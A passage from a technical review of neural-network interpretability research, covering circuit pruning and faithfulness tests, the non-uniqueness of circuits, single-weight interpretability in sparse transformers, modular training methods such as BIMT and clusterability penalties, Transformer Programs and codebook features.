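Part of the problem comes from the LayerNorm just before the unembedding. As in the SoLU models, it removes differences in the overall size of its input. Pruning deletes most of what the layers write to the residual stream, and Drori found that the stream's values before this LayerNorm were smaller in the pruned models. The LayerNorm then scales them up more than it would in the full model.

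Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that 50 nodes in the full model each add 0.1 in the direction that favours "she", and that the LayerNorm divides the stream by 10:

| | Nodes | Total signal | Divided by | Signal after the LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 50 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Pruned circuit | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pruned circuit, scale frozen | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 |

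The pruned circuit keeps only 5 of the 50 nodes that produce the final signal in the full model. It still produces the same signal because pruning has also removed nearly everything else from the stream, so the circuit looks complete even though the other 45 nodes are missing.

To close this loophole, Drori ran the full model on each batch of prompts, saved the numbers that every LayerNorm divided by, and reused them in the pruned model. The circuits became much larger at any given loss. They also handled same-gender prompts better in the model with a width of 3,072 but worse in the model with a width of 1,024, which surprised him. He had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and reused them for all 100 runs, so an unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. He still thinks freezing these numbers is right in principle, but it does not make the circuits faithful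 by itself.

Gao and colleagues' models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant of LayerNorm that also divides by the size of the vector, so their circuits could probably benefit in the same way. The effect may be weaker with mean ablation, because deleted nodes still add their average values to the residual stream.

### Ablating whatever hurts the circuit most

Drori limits his conclusion to the pruning method. His results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is promising, because a sparse model could have simple circuits that this method fails to find. He also thinks that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, although the pronoun circuit would then have had about 100 nodes, many more than he had hoped for such a simple task. He proposes to find a good measure of faithfulness, change the pruning to satisfy it, and then check whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

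Finding a good measure is difficult. Drori ranked nodes by how much the task loss rises when he deletes each one, and counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit he looked at scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active on most inputs and had no clear meaning. He suspects they only keep the activations in their usual range, much as a constant would, so a circuit without them could perhaps still be a good explanation.

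The commenter who pointed out the cancelling nodes proposed a stricter test. The usual test deletes everything outside the circuit at once. The stricter one looks for the *part* of the remainder whose deletion does the most damage. If C is the set of nodes in the circuit and L(D) is the task loss after deleting a set of nodes D, the two tests measure:

Usual test: L(everything outside C)

Adversarial test: the maximum of L(D) over all sets D outside C

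An optimiser searches for the worst set D by gradient ascent, adjusting a mask to raise the loss. This would expose the circuit that kept node A and dropped node B, because the optimiser can leave B in place, so that B's −5 again cancels A's +5 and the circuit's answer disappears. A faithful circuit should pass the test, since the nodes outside it are supposed to be irrelevant whether or not they are present. According to the commenter, the test also makes it unnecessary to freeze the LayerNorm.

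An optimiser that could choose a different set to delete for every input could combine bits of random noise to break even a faithful circuit, so the commenter's group makes it choose one set for a whole batch of inputs. A version that needs less compute deletes random subsets instead of the worst one. Gao and colleagues expect that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Drori thinks causal scrubbing is the right general approach but may be too strict.

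He also asked for similar tests of attribution graphs, which trace how the features of transcoders influence one another on a given prompt. He expected these graphs to be more faithful, because researchers don't directly optimise the model's loss when pruning them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason for caution. It studies transcoders whose features can write to several later layers, using a toy network that computes logical functions by a known method. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same output. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this because the shortcuts made the description sparser, so here too, favouring small explanations led to wrong ones. The evidence from real language models is preliminary.

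### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several different circuits may agree perfectly with the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

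They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, for a total of about 45,500. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and intervening on groups of neurons to find ones that behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

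As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but it did not clearly fall further beyond four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

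XOR has only four possible inputs (apart from a little added noise), so it is easy to reproduce, and many of the 85 circuits presumably share most of their parts. The networks were also dense, so the experiment cannot show whether sparse training would leave fewer alternatives. Still, choosing the smallest circuit is not a satisfying answer, and Méloux and colleagues question whether an entirely different explanation should be dismissed because it has one more node.

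They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations. This argument does not apply to Drori's two-name circuits, which agreed on the pruning prompts but made opposite predictions on others.

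The method of comparison can also create or hide differences between circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of an eight-layer transformer to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They listed the ten highest-ranked attention heads in each of two circuits, one from a dense model and one from a model with 75% of its weights at zero, and measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.67, equivalent to the lists sharing eight of their ten heads. But many heads were tied, and the program ordered tied heads by their position in the model, which favoured the same positions in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.03.

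For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.16, about what chance would give. This does not prove that the two models use different methods, because separately trained models could do the same thing in differently numbered heads. The results of repeatedly extracting circuits from the *same* model are more worrying. These circuits overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but in the 75% sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Agreement between the rankings of the connections was more clearly above chance.

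Sheng and Fu also found evidence that the sparse model can use extracted nodes in the way its circuits indicate. The circuits for proofs that combined two logical rules contained nodes that were missing from the circuits for either rule alone. Deleting these extra nodes from the model lowered its accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

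### Describing one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim study single weights instead of extracting circuits. They delete one weight, leave the rest of the model intact, and look for a short description of when that weight matters. Because they delete one weight at a time, they cannot produce a new behaviour by choosing a convenient combination of deletions. They also test the weight on ordinary text rather than on a single task.

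For each weight, they measure how much deleting it changes the model's predictions at every token, and collect the tokens that account for 90% of the total change. A language model (Google's Gemini 3 Flash in most runs) reads these tokens in context and writes 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions. Each function f returns true or false for a token. For example, f might return true if the token is "import" or "from".

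To test a function, they restore the weight only at the tokens where f is true, and then only at the tokens where it is false. Let CE₀ be the loss of the intact model and ΔCE the increase when the weight is absent everywhere. CE_f is the loss with the weight restored where f is true, and CE_¬f is the loss with it restored where f is false. Then:

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀) / ΔCE

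score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it where f is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, so the recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true for no more than half of all tokens. Without that cap, a function that is always true would get a perfect score even though it would be useless as an explanation. A function that picks half the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

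A description might still fit only the text that inspired it, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also tested each one on text that the language model had not seen. They studied one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's post, and Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The strictest measure, which they call the robust rate, requires a high average score over ten new samples of text and enough consistency between samples to rule out luck:

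| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages cover only nonzero weights. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns and may come from an earlier version of the analysis. The ICML version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one new sample. The robust rates are the safest to quote, and they show the largest relative gap between sparse and dense models.

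The ranking of the models is more reliable than the rates. Using a different language model to write the descriptions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always ranked higher. Part of the gap may arise because a single weight in a dense model usually has very little effect, which makes any description of it hard to test. The sparse models had many weights with a large effect, and about a quarter of those were robustly interpretable. A dense model might still have readable parts that are larger than a single weight.

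Most of the successful descriptions are simple. They typically check whether the current token is on a short list, and sometimes check neighbouring tokens too. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers and has nine incoming weights, with separate weights for numbers of one, two and three digits. Descriptions of other weights need more context. One such weight makes a closing quotation mark less likely inside an open string. The best description of it based on the current token alone scored −0.98, but the score rose to 0.83 when the description could also check the eight previous tokens.

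The method also provides an independent check on the circuit that closes quotation marks. Its two detector neurons read the embeddings through one weight each, and these weights scored 0.99 and 0.98, with descriptions about double and single quotation marks. Because the rest of the model was intact, this is better evidence than pruning that the weights have the same role in normal use. But the descriptions only predict when a weight matters, on text similar to the training data. Finding out what the weight computes, or how the later attention head uses the result, still requires tracing the connections.

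## Training networks to form separate modules

Connections are easier to trace when they stay within a small part of the network. Weight sparsity limits how many connections a neuron has, but not where they lead. Some researchers have therefore trained networks to split into modules, which are groups of units connected strongly to one another and weakly to the rest of the network. This definition depends on the weights, not on what the units do. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to train modular networks, calls this property structural modularity and treats finding out what each module does as a separate step.

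A network can be modular without being understandable. For example, two tangled networks treated as a single network form two completely separate modules, but each module is as hard to understand as before.

A network can also be sparse without being modular. Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 4,950 neurons, one for every pair of inputs. Each neuron connects to only two of the 100 inputs, but any division of the inputs into two halves leaves 50 × 50 = 2,500 neurons connected to both.

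### How modular ordinary networks are

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured modularity in networks that nobody had trained to be modular. They used an algorithm to divide the neurons into 12 groups and scored the division by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

W(X_i, rest) is the total size of the weights that connect group X_i to other groups, ignoring their signs. vol(X_i) is the sum of the connections of each neuron in the group, which counts internal connections twice. If a group's internal connections total 9 and its external ones total 2, it contributes 2 / (2 × 9 + 2) = 0.1. With 12 groups, the score runs from 0, for completely separate groups, to 12.

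Networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons scored between 10.2 and 10.4 before training. Training on images of handwritten digits or clothes lowered the score in most cases, but not to near zero. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier study with a similar measure, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

A low score can also result from having a few large weights and many small ones. To check, Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the trained network with the shuffled versions. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, lowered the n-cut of the fully connected networks and made them more modular relative to their shuffled versions. An L1 penalty on the weights also lowered the n-cut before pruning, but it made the networks less modular relative to their shuffled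 versions, so a sparsity penalty can improve the score without arranging the weights more modularly.

In one experiment, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum. It could have processed the two halves separately and combined the results at the end. Comparison networks saw two digits of the same class and only had to name that class. The adding networks were more modular relative to their shuffled versions, but their n-cut was no lower. Ordinary training seems to add little modularity even when the task clearly splits into parts.

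Architecture can also affect modularity. Filan and colleagues measured six large image classifiers and found that each was more modular than nearly all of its shuffled versions. Inception-V3 was also quite modular in absolute terms, which the researchers attribute to its design, where information flows through parallel branches.

The modules researchers find depend on how they look for them. In *Clustering Units in Neural Networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) found different modules when they grouped units by their relation to the inputs than when they grouped them by their relation to the outputs. They also found that dropout greatly increased modularity. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber looked for functional modules by learning masks over a network's weights. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) cite that work and Filan and colleagues' as evidence that ordinary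 networks are somewhat modular.

Filan and colleagues found two ways to increase modularity without changing the architecture. One penalizes certain eigenvalues of the network's connection graph, which are small when the graph is easy to divide. The other changes only the starting weights, by assigning every hidden neuron to a random group, then strengthening connections within groups and weakening the others. With four groups, for example, one could multiply weights within a group by 2.5 and all others by 0.5, which leaves the average size unchanged. In small fully connected networks, these methods reduce accuracy only slightly.

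### Charging each connection for its length

Liu and colleagues' method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), uses a different penalty. They note that a long connection in a brain uses energy and takes up space, while reordering the neurons in a layer of an artificial network changes neither the network's output nor the usual penalties. Training with those penalties therefore doesn't favor placing neurons that work together near each other.

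BIMT gives every neuron a position. In the basic version, each layer is a row of evenly spaced neurons, and the rows lie one above another, a distance y apart. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance between its two neurons plus y. Training then minimises

loss = prediction error + λ (Σ d|w| + Σ y|b|)

where w is the weight of a connection, b is a neuron's bias and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the rows had no width, every d would equal y and this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Because they do have width, a long connection has to reduce the error by more than a short one to be worth keeping.

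The network keeps an ordinary, fully connected architecture, so any neuron can still connect to any neuron in the next layer. The neurons' positions appear only in the penalty.

Training also swaps neurons, because a useful neuron may start in the wrong place. Suppose each layer has one unit on the left and one on the right, 2 apart, and the layers are 0.5 apart. The left hidden neuron connects only to the input and output on the right, and the right hidden neuron only to those on the left, all with weights of 1:

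| | Connections | Length of each | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 4 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 10 |
| After the swap | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The swap moves each hidden neuron together with its incoming and outgoing weights, so the network still computes the same function. Ordinary training could reach this layout only by shrinking the four long connections while growing four short ones. Training might get stuck, because each neuron would mix the two inputs during this change and the predictions could get worse.

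Trying every possible order would take too long, so every 200 steps the program picks the neurons in each layer with the largest total weight. It swaps each of them with whichever neuron in the same layer lowers the penalty most, if any swap lowers it. A swap changes only the layout, but the new layout affects which weights the penalty shrinks next.

### What appeared in the diagrams

Liu and colleagues tested BIMT on eight small tasks:

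| Task | Measure | Without BIMT | With BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Error | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas with shared parts | Error | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| A formula inside another | Error | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Separating two crescents of points | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Modular addition | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Combining permutations | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression from an example | Error | 0.000072 | 0.00018 |
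| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The formulas gave the clearest results. In the first task, one output was x₂² + sin(πx₄) and the other was (x₁ + x₃)³. The network split into two separate modules, one for each output, and each module used the two inputs it needed. In the second task, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one layer had three active neurons, one for each square. In the third task, the network had to compute the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²). One layer had a single active neuron, whose value closely tracked the quantity under the square root. The error on this task rose elevenfold but remained small.

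For modular addition, the network had to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. It formed three parallel modules, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Each module may supply part of the evidence, with the output layer adding the parts together. This seems more likely than a majority vote, the comparison Liu and colleagues make, because if each module could find the answer alone, the other two would still give the right answer after one was removed. If so, studying one module in isolation would not show how the network reaches its answer.

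The permutation task shows how easy it is to read too much into a neat diagram. The network had to combine any two of the 24 ways to reorder four objects. Only nine embedding neurons stayed active, which matches the number of entries in the 3 × 3 matrices that can represent these reorderings. One neuron indicated whether a reordering was even or odd. But the best linear transformation from the matrices to the nine neuron values left a relative squared error of 0.56, so the network had learned something related to the matrices but not simply a linear transformation of them.

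In the regression task, a two-layer transformer received one example of a number and its multiple, and had to multiply a new number by the same factor. No single neuron in the layer the researchers examined encoded this factor, but some pairs of neurons encoded it nonlinearly. The researchers also changed the architecture by removing LayerNorm, which conflicts with the aim of sparsity. In the modified attention layers, two neurons can swap places only within the same attention head, so fewer swaps are possible.

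The diagrams make the modules look more separate than they are. Each line's thickness is proportional to its weight relative to the largest in that layer, so the lines for small weights are too thin to see. The researchers tested some networks further and found, for instance, that removing any visible weight from the network that separates the crescents changed the boundary and caused mistakes.

They also found that adding random noise of about one millionth to the starting weights considerably changed the final connections in the modular addition network. The new networks still had similar tree-like structures, but a diagram of one would show little about the exact wiring of another.

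### Testing the networks with automated circuit discovery

*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested whether brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) has benefits beyond clearer network diagrams. It compared five ways of training fully connected networks to classify handwritten digits: no penalty, an ordinary L1 penalty, L1 with neuron swaps, L1 with a penalty on connection length, and full BIMT.

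Nainani looked for a circuit that detects closed circles by comparing pairs of digits such as 3 and 8. Nainani first ran the network on both images, then reran it on the 3 with one neuron's activation replaced by its value from the run on the 8. The neuron counted as relevant if this moved the output towards the output for an 8. The most relevant neurons in each layer formed the circuit. A second circuit, for straight lines, came from pairs such as 4 and 9.

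One measure was the difference between the circuit's final scores and those of the whole network. Another was the share of connections absent from the circuit:

| Training | Difference, circles | Difference, lines | Connections absent, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86% |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 96% |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96% |
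| L1 with charges for length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98% |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 99% |

Most of the improvement over the unpenalised network comes from the L1 penalty, which does not depend on the network's layout. BIMT did better than L1 alone on circles and about as well on lines. When Nainani ran the circle circuits on images of 3s and 8s, the BIMT circuit was right 97% of the time and the L1 circuit 96%.

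The intervals in the table reflect variation across samples of images, not across training runs. Only one network was trained each way, so a gap between two networks may be due to chance, especially since Liu and colleagues found that tiny changes at the start of training can alter the final wiring. The size of the difference also depends on the scale of the network's scores, which a penalty on weights may reduce.

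Nainani also reports that BIMT circuits took the least time to find, but the advantage over L1 was less than 2%. Running the finished BIMT network took about 2% longer than running the L1 network. The two networks have the same architecture and should take about the same time to run, so differences of this size may not mean much. During training, BIMT and the other methods with swaps needed about one and a half times as much memory and far more time.

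The circuits are sparser partly because the whole BIMT network has fewer strong connections. The experiment did not measure whether the circuits stay within modules or whether a person can understand them. It also did not test the circle circuit on other digits with circles, such as 0 and 9. Nainani warns that if training removes too many connections, the remaining neurons may all become polysemantic, in which case finding the circuit would not explain how it works. The results support using sparsity to find small circuits, but only slightly support the idea that spatial layout helps.

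### Rewarding connections inside fixed groups

Another approach sets the groups before training. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reported that modules formed this way learned smaller, disjoint circuits for different image labels. Golechha withdrew the paper in July 2025, saying that some interpretations were incorrect and that the techniques had not scaled well. The corrected results are in a new paper by a larger team, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025).

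The team divides the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into k equal blocks and pairs them up, so that the first block of inputs belongs with the first block of outputs. They define the clusterability of the matrix as

C = (sum of squared weights inside the pairs) / (sum of all squared weights)

If the weights are distributed without regard to the groups, C is about 1/k. Training subtracts λC from the usual loss, which pushes the network to concentrate its weights inside the groups. This is again a training penalty on an ordinary architecture. An architectural version would remove the connections between groups before training.

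Squaring the weights makes small connections seem less important than they may be. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two neurons, divided into two groups with one of each. If the weights within groups are 3 and the weights between groups are 1, then C = (9 + 9) / (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9, although a quarter of the total weight, before squaring, is between the groups.

The same issue affects the scores for Pythia-70m, the small language model that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also studied:

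| Groups | Expected by chance | Before the new training | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The penalty clearly works, since the original model was hardly more modular than chance. A score of 0.97 means that connections between groups are typically about a ninth as large as those within groups. But with four groups, there are three times as many possible connections between groups as within them, so the modules could still exchange a fair amount of information.

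The choice of groups is arbitrary. The team also tried an algorithm that groups weights that change together during training. This gave a slightly better start, but the advantage disappeared with further training.

### Smaller circuits without specialised modules

Golechha and colleagues compared circuit sizes in an ordinary and a modular version of a small network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten kinds of objects. For each label, they repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute to it and counted the parameters left. The ordinary network's circuits had on average 61% more parameters than the modular network's. They found similar results for handwritten digits.

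By their count, the connections between modules make up only 0.4% of the network's parameters, so deleting those alone could not explain the gap. But deleting them can make other weights unnecessary. Nearly all of this network's parameters lie in one layer that feeds 64 neurons. If a label needs only one group of 16 neurons, pruning can also remove the weights that feed the other 48. This probably explains part of the reduction.

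To see whether the modules had separate jobs, the team switched off all but one of the four modules, then switched off only that one. In the CIFAR-10 network, one module was enough to recognise trucks, and recognition of trucks collapsed without it. The same was true of another module for ships, and that module also helped with aeroplanes and birds, perhaps because all three have a pointed front. Groups made by dividing an ordinary network also specialised, so the modules' apparent specialisation cannot be attributed to the penalty.

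The larger models gave less encouraging results. The team trained a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma on chemistry questions. Its modules hardly specialised in any category of question, whether or not the training included the penalty, and the modular version performed worse. The results for GPT-2 are hard to use because the researchers interpret the same chart in opposite ways. In the main text, they conclude that fewer modules can handle a given example on their own in the modular model than in the ordinary one. In an appendix, they conclude that more can.

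Modularity did not necessarily reduce performance on the simpler tasks. A one-layer transformer solved modular addition completely even though every component was fully clusterable. It apparently used the same algorithm as an ordinary network.

Golechha and colleagues also argue that modules leave less room for superposition. A layer of 64 neurons can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than four separate layers of 16. They suggest this would make it easier for sparse autoencoders to find the features, but they did not train any to check. The argument assumes that each feature stays within one module. If several modules receive information about the same feature, that feature can still be spread across them. Features within a module can also still overlap.

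They conclude that the modules did not bring the expected benefits for interpretability, and suggest that they may have looked for modules at the wrong scale. One possible reason is that their penalty applies to each weight matrix separately. Unless the groups match from one matrix to the next, a later layer can mix what an earlier layer kept separate. BIMT avoids this by penalising the whole network at once, so its modules for the two independent formulas could run from the inputs to the outputs.

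## Keeping variables apart inside a transformer

All layers in a transformer write to the same residual stream, so later layers can mix what earlier ones kept separate. If one head adds 3 in some direction and another adds −1, the stream holds 2 in that direction, and the next layer responds as if a single head had added 2. A researcher can record what each head wrote during a run, but more than one component can write to the same direction. Finding out which components a later layer depends on requires comparing the directions it reads with those that every earlier component writes. Some designs therefore restrict where or what a component can write.

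### A slot for every variable

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) give each component its own part of the stream. They build on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Other researchers had written RASP programs by hand and compiled them into network weights. Friedman and colleagues instead train a restricted transformer, called a Transformer Program, and then convert it into Python code that computes the same function.

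The stream holds a set of named variables. A variable with k possible values takes up k numbers, one of which is 1 while the others are 0. The stream starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each head appends its output as k new numbers instead of adding it to the existing ones. With L layers of H heads each, the stream grows to (2 + LH) × k numbers.

A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and uses a table that pairs each possible query with exactly one key. At each position, the head finds the nearest position with the matching key and copies the value from there. If no key matches, it copies from the start token. Larger programs also have heads that count the matches, and MLP layers that work as lookup tables on two variables. Finally, a classifier scores every possible answer by adding contributions from the variables. Unlike the rest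 of the network, the classifier keeps continuous weights.

Gradient descent needs small adjustments, but a head either reads a variable or does not. During training, each head therefore reads a weighted mixture of the candidates. Candidate i has a trainable score φ_i, and its share of the mixture is

exp((φ_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((φ_j + g_j)/τ)

where g_i is random noise, which makes training try different choices, and τ is a temperature. If two candidates have scores of 2 and 1 after the noise, the first gets 58% of the mixture at a temperature of 3, 73% at 1 and over 99.99% at 0.1. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 over the course of training, so the mixture gradually turns into a choice. They then keep only the most likely option for each choice.

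### A program with two heads

Their smallest example has two layers with one head each and no MLP layers. The input alternates between letters and numbers and ends with a letter. The program has to output the number that followed this letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For example, after b3c4a3c the answer is 4.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
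| Token | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| First head's output | start | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

The first head uses positions as its query and key, and copies the previous token. The second head uses the current token as its query and the first head's output as its key. At position 7 the token is c, so the second head attends to position 4, where the first head's output is c, and copies the token there, which is 4. If the last letter were d, nothing would match and the head would copy the start token, which the classifier can treat as "unknown". Elhage and colleagues had found the same two-step pattern, called an induction head, in ordinary transformers.

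In one line of the code, the first head at position 9 copies the start token instead of the token at position 8. This looks like a mistake but does no harm, because position 9 always holds the final letter, and the second head needs the first head's output only at positions with numbers. The program answered every test example correctly, and a person can work out from the code what it will do on any input. It therefore meets the strictest standard of a clean circuit, though the task is very easy.

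### Longer inputs and complete answers

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on seven harder tasks, with inputs of up to 16 tokens for the two bracket tasks and up to 8 for the rest. They measured the share of output tokens that were correct. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, repeated the experiments, added addition, and also measured the share of answers with no mistakes at all:

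| Task | Tokens correct, Friedman | Tokens correct, Lee | Whole answers correct, Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count how often each token occurs | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 99.96% | 99.8% |
| Check brackets of one kind | 99.3% | 99.9% | 98.6% |
| Check brackets of two kinds | 99.1% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Count tokens that are equally common | 98.4% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
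| Rank tokens by frequency | 75.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Add two numbers | – | 75.1% | 2.7% |

These are the best programs from many training runs. Standard transformers did better on most tasks, except those that mainly involve counting, probably because Transformer Programs have counting built in. When Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and vocabulary size from 8 to 16, both kinds of network got worse, but the programs worsened much more and were over 50 percentage points behind in the hardest setting. On real text, the programs did slightly better than a small standard transformer at labelling names in news sentences and about as well on most text classification tasks.

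The main problem seems to be training. A person can write a Transformer Program that reverses an input of any length using two layers with one head each. On inputs of up to 16 tokens, a model with this architecture trained from random weights got only about 24% of tokens right. Friedman and colleagues then set the variables that each component reads and the heads' matching tables by hand, and trained the rest. Two of three runs reached 99.9% accuracy, and the third reached 81%. When they left the second head's matching table or either head's choice of variables random, accuracy was between 14% and 44%.

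Lowering the temperature can also destroy a good solution. At one point in training on addition, the model with soft choices got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the Python program that Lee and colleagues extracted then got 14.2%. Longer training gave the network time to adapt to sharper choices, but the final result was still only 56.1%.

### Readable lines in an unreadable program

Separating variables helps little if a program has too many of them to follow. The sorting program that Friedman and colleagues examined has about 300 lines, not counting its classifier weights, and it doesn't sort the way a programmer would. One head looks for a 1 when filling the early positions of the answer and for a 4 when filling the later ones, and raises the score of whichever it finds. Many such adjustments together produce the right order. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the programs can be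 complicated and unintuitive. For complex tasks, they suggest reading a program as a collection of understandable functions instead of one understandable algorithm.

Lee and colleagues found out how far this gets in a program that ranks tokens by frequency. It has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should return 4, 3, 1, but it returns 4, 4, 1. They traced the mistake in the second position to a head that counts the 4s:

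| Contribution to the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the 4s | −8.58 | −1.45 |
| Everything else | 15.89 | 15.80 |
| Total | 7.31 | 14.35 |

The head counts correctly, but the classifier's weights cause the count to strongly lower the right answer's score. This explains the mistake only in part, because "everything else" includes the output of dozens of other components, some of which also depend on the count. The slots keep the variables apart until the classifier adds up their contributions, which brings back the problem of the shared stream. Lee and colleagues could explain particular answers this way but did not recover the whole algorithm.

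The restrictions partly explain why the programs are long. A head can test whether two values are equal, but it cannot directly test whether one position comes before another, which the ranking task requires for breaking ties. A correct program that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand does this with a lookup table, whose size grows roughly as N^V, where N is the input length and V is the vocabulary size. With 8 positions and 6 tokens, the table would have about 260,000 entries. Lee and colleagues do not claim that this is the shortest solution.

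On a simpler task, reading the code was very useful. One program that counts how often each token occurs got every test example right, but an automatic search then found that it answers six for seven 4s. In the code, the program counts to seven correctly, but seven is missing from its list of possible answers because no training example had needed it. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, each of which got all 335,922 possible inputs right. One could run the same exhaustive check on any network with so few inputs, but the code also revealed the cause of the error.

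*Weights to Code* (2026) also aims to extract readable programs, from a design called the Discrete Transformer.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, leave the shared stream in place but limit what a component can add to it. Each component gets a codebook, a learned list of vectors called codes, typically 10,000 of them. When the component produces a vector a, the network compares it with every code c_i by cosine similarity:

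sim(a, c_i) = (a · c_i) / (|a| |c_i|)

The network then replaces a with the sum of the k most similar codes. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and k is 1. The vector (3, 1) has similarities of 0.95, 0.32 and −0.95, so the network replaces it with (1, 0). It also replaces (30, 10) with (1, 0), because the similarity ignores a vector's length.

This discards much of the information. Choosing one code from 10,000 conveys about 14 bits, and choosing eight conveys 91, while an ordinary vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers holds 16,384 bits. Codes outside the top k contribute exactly zero, so the model cannot encode features in weak activations the way SoLU models seem to.

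Tamkin and colleagues usually start from a trained model, insert the codebooks, and train the whole network further. They add the squared distance between each vector and its replacement to the loss. This stops the codes from growing without limit. The choice of codes has no gradient, so they update only the codes that the network chose.

### A network that tracks 100 states

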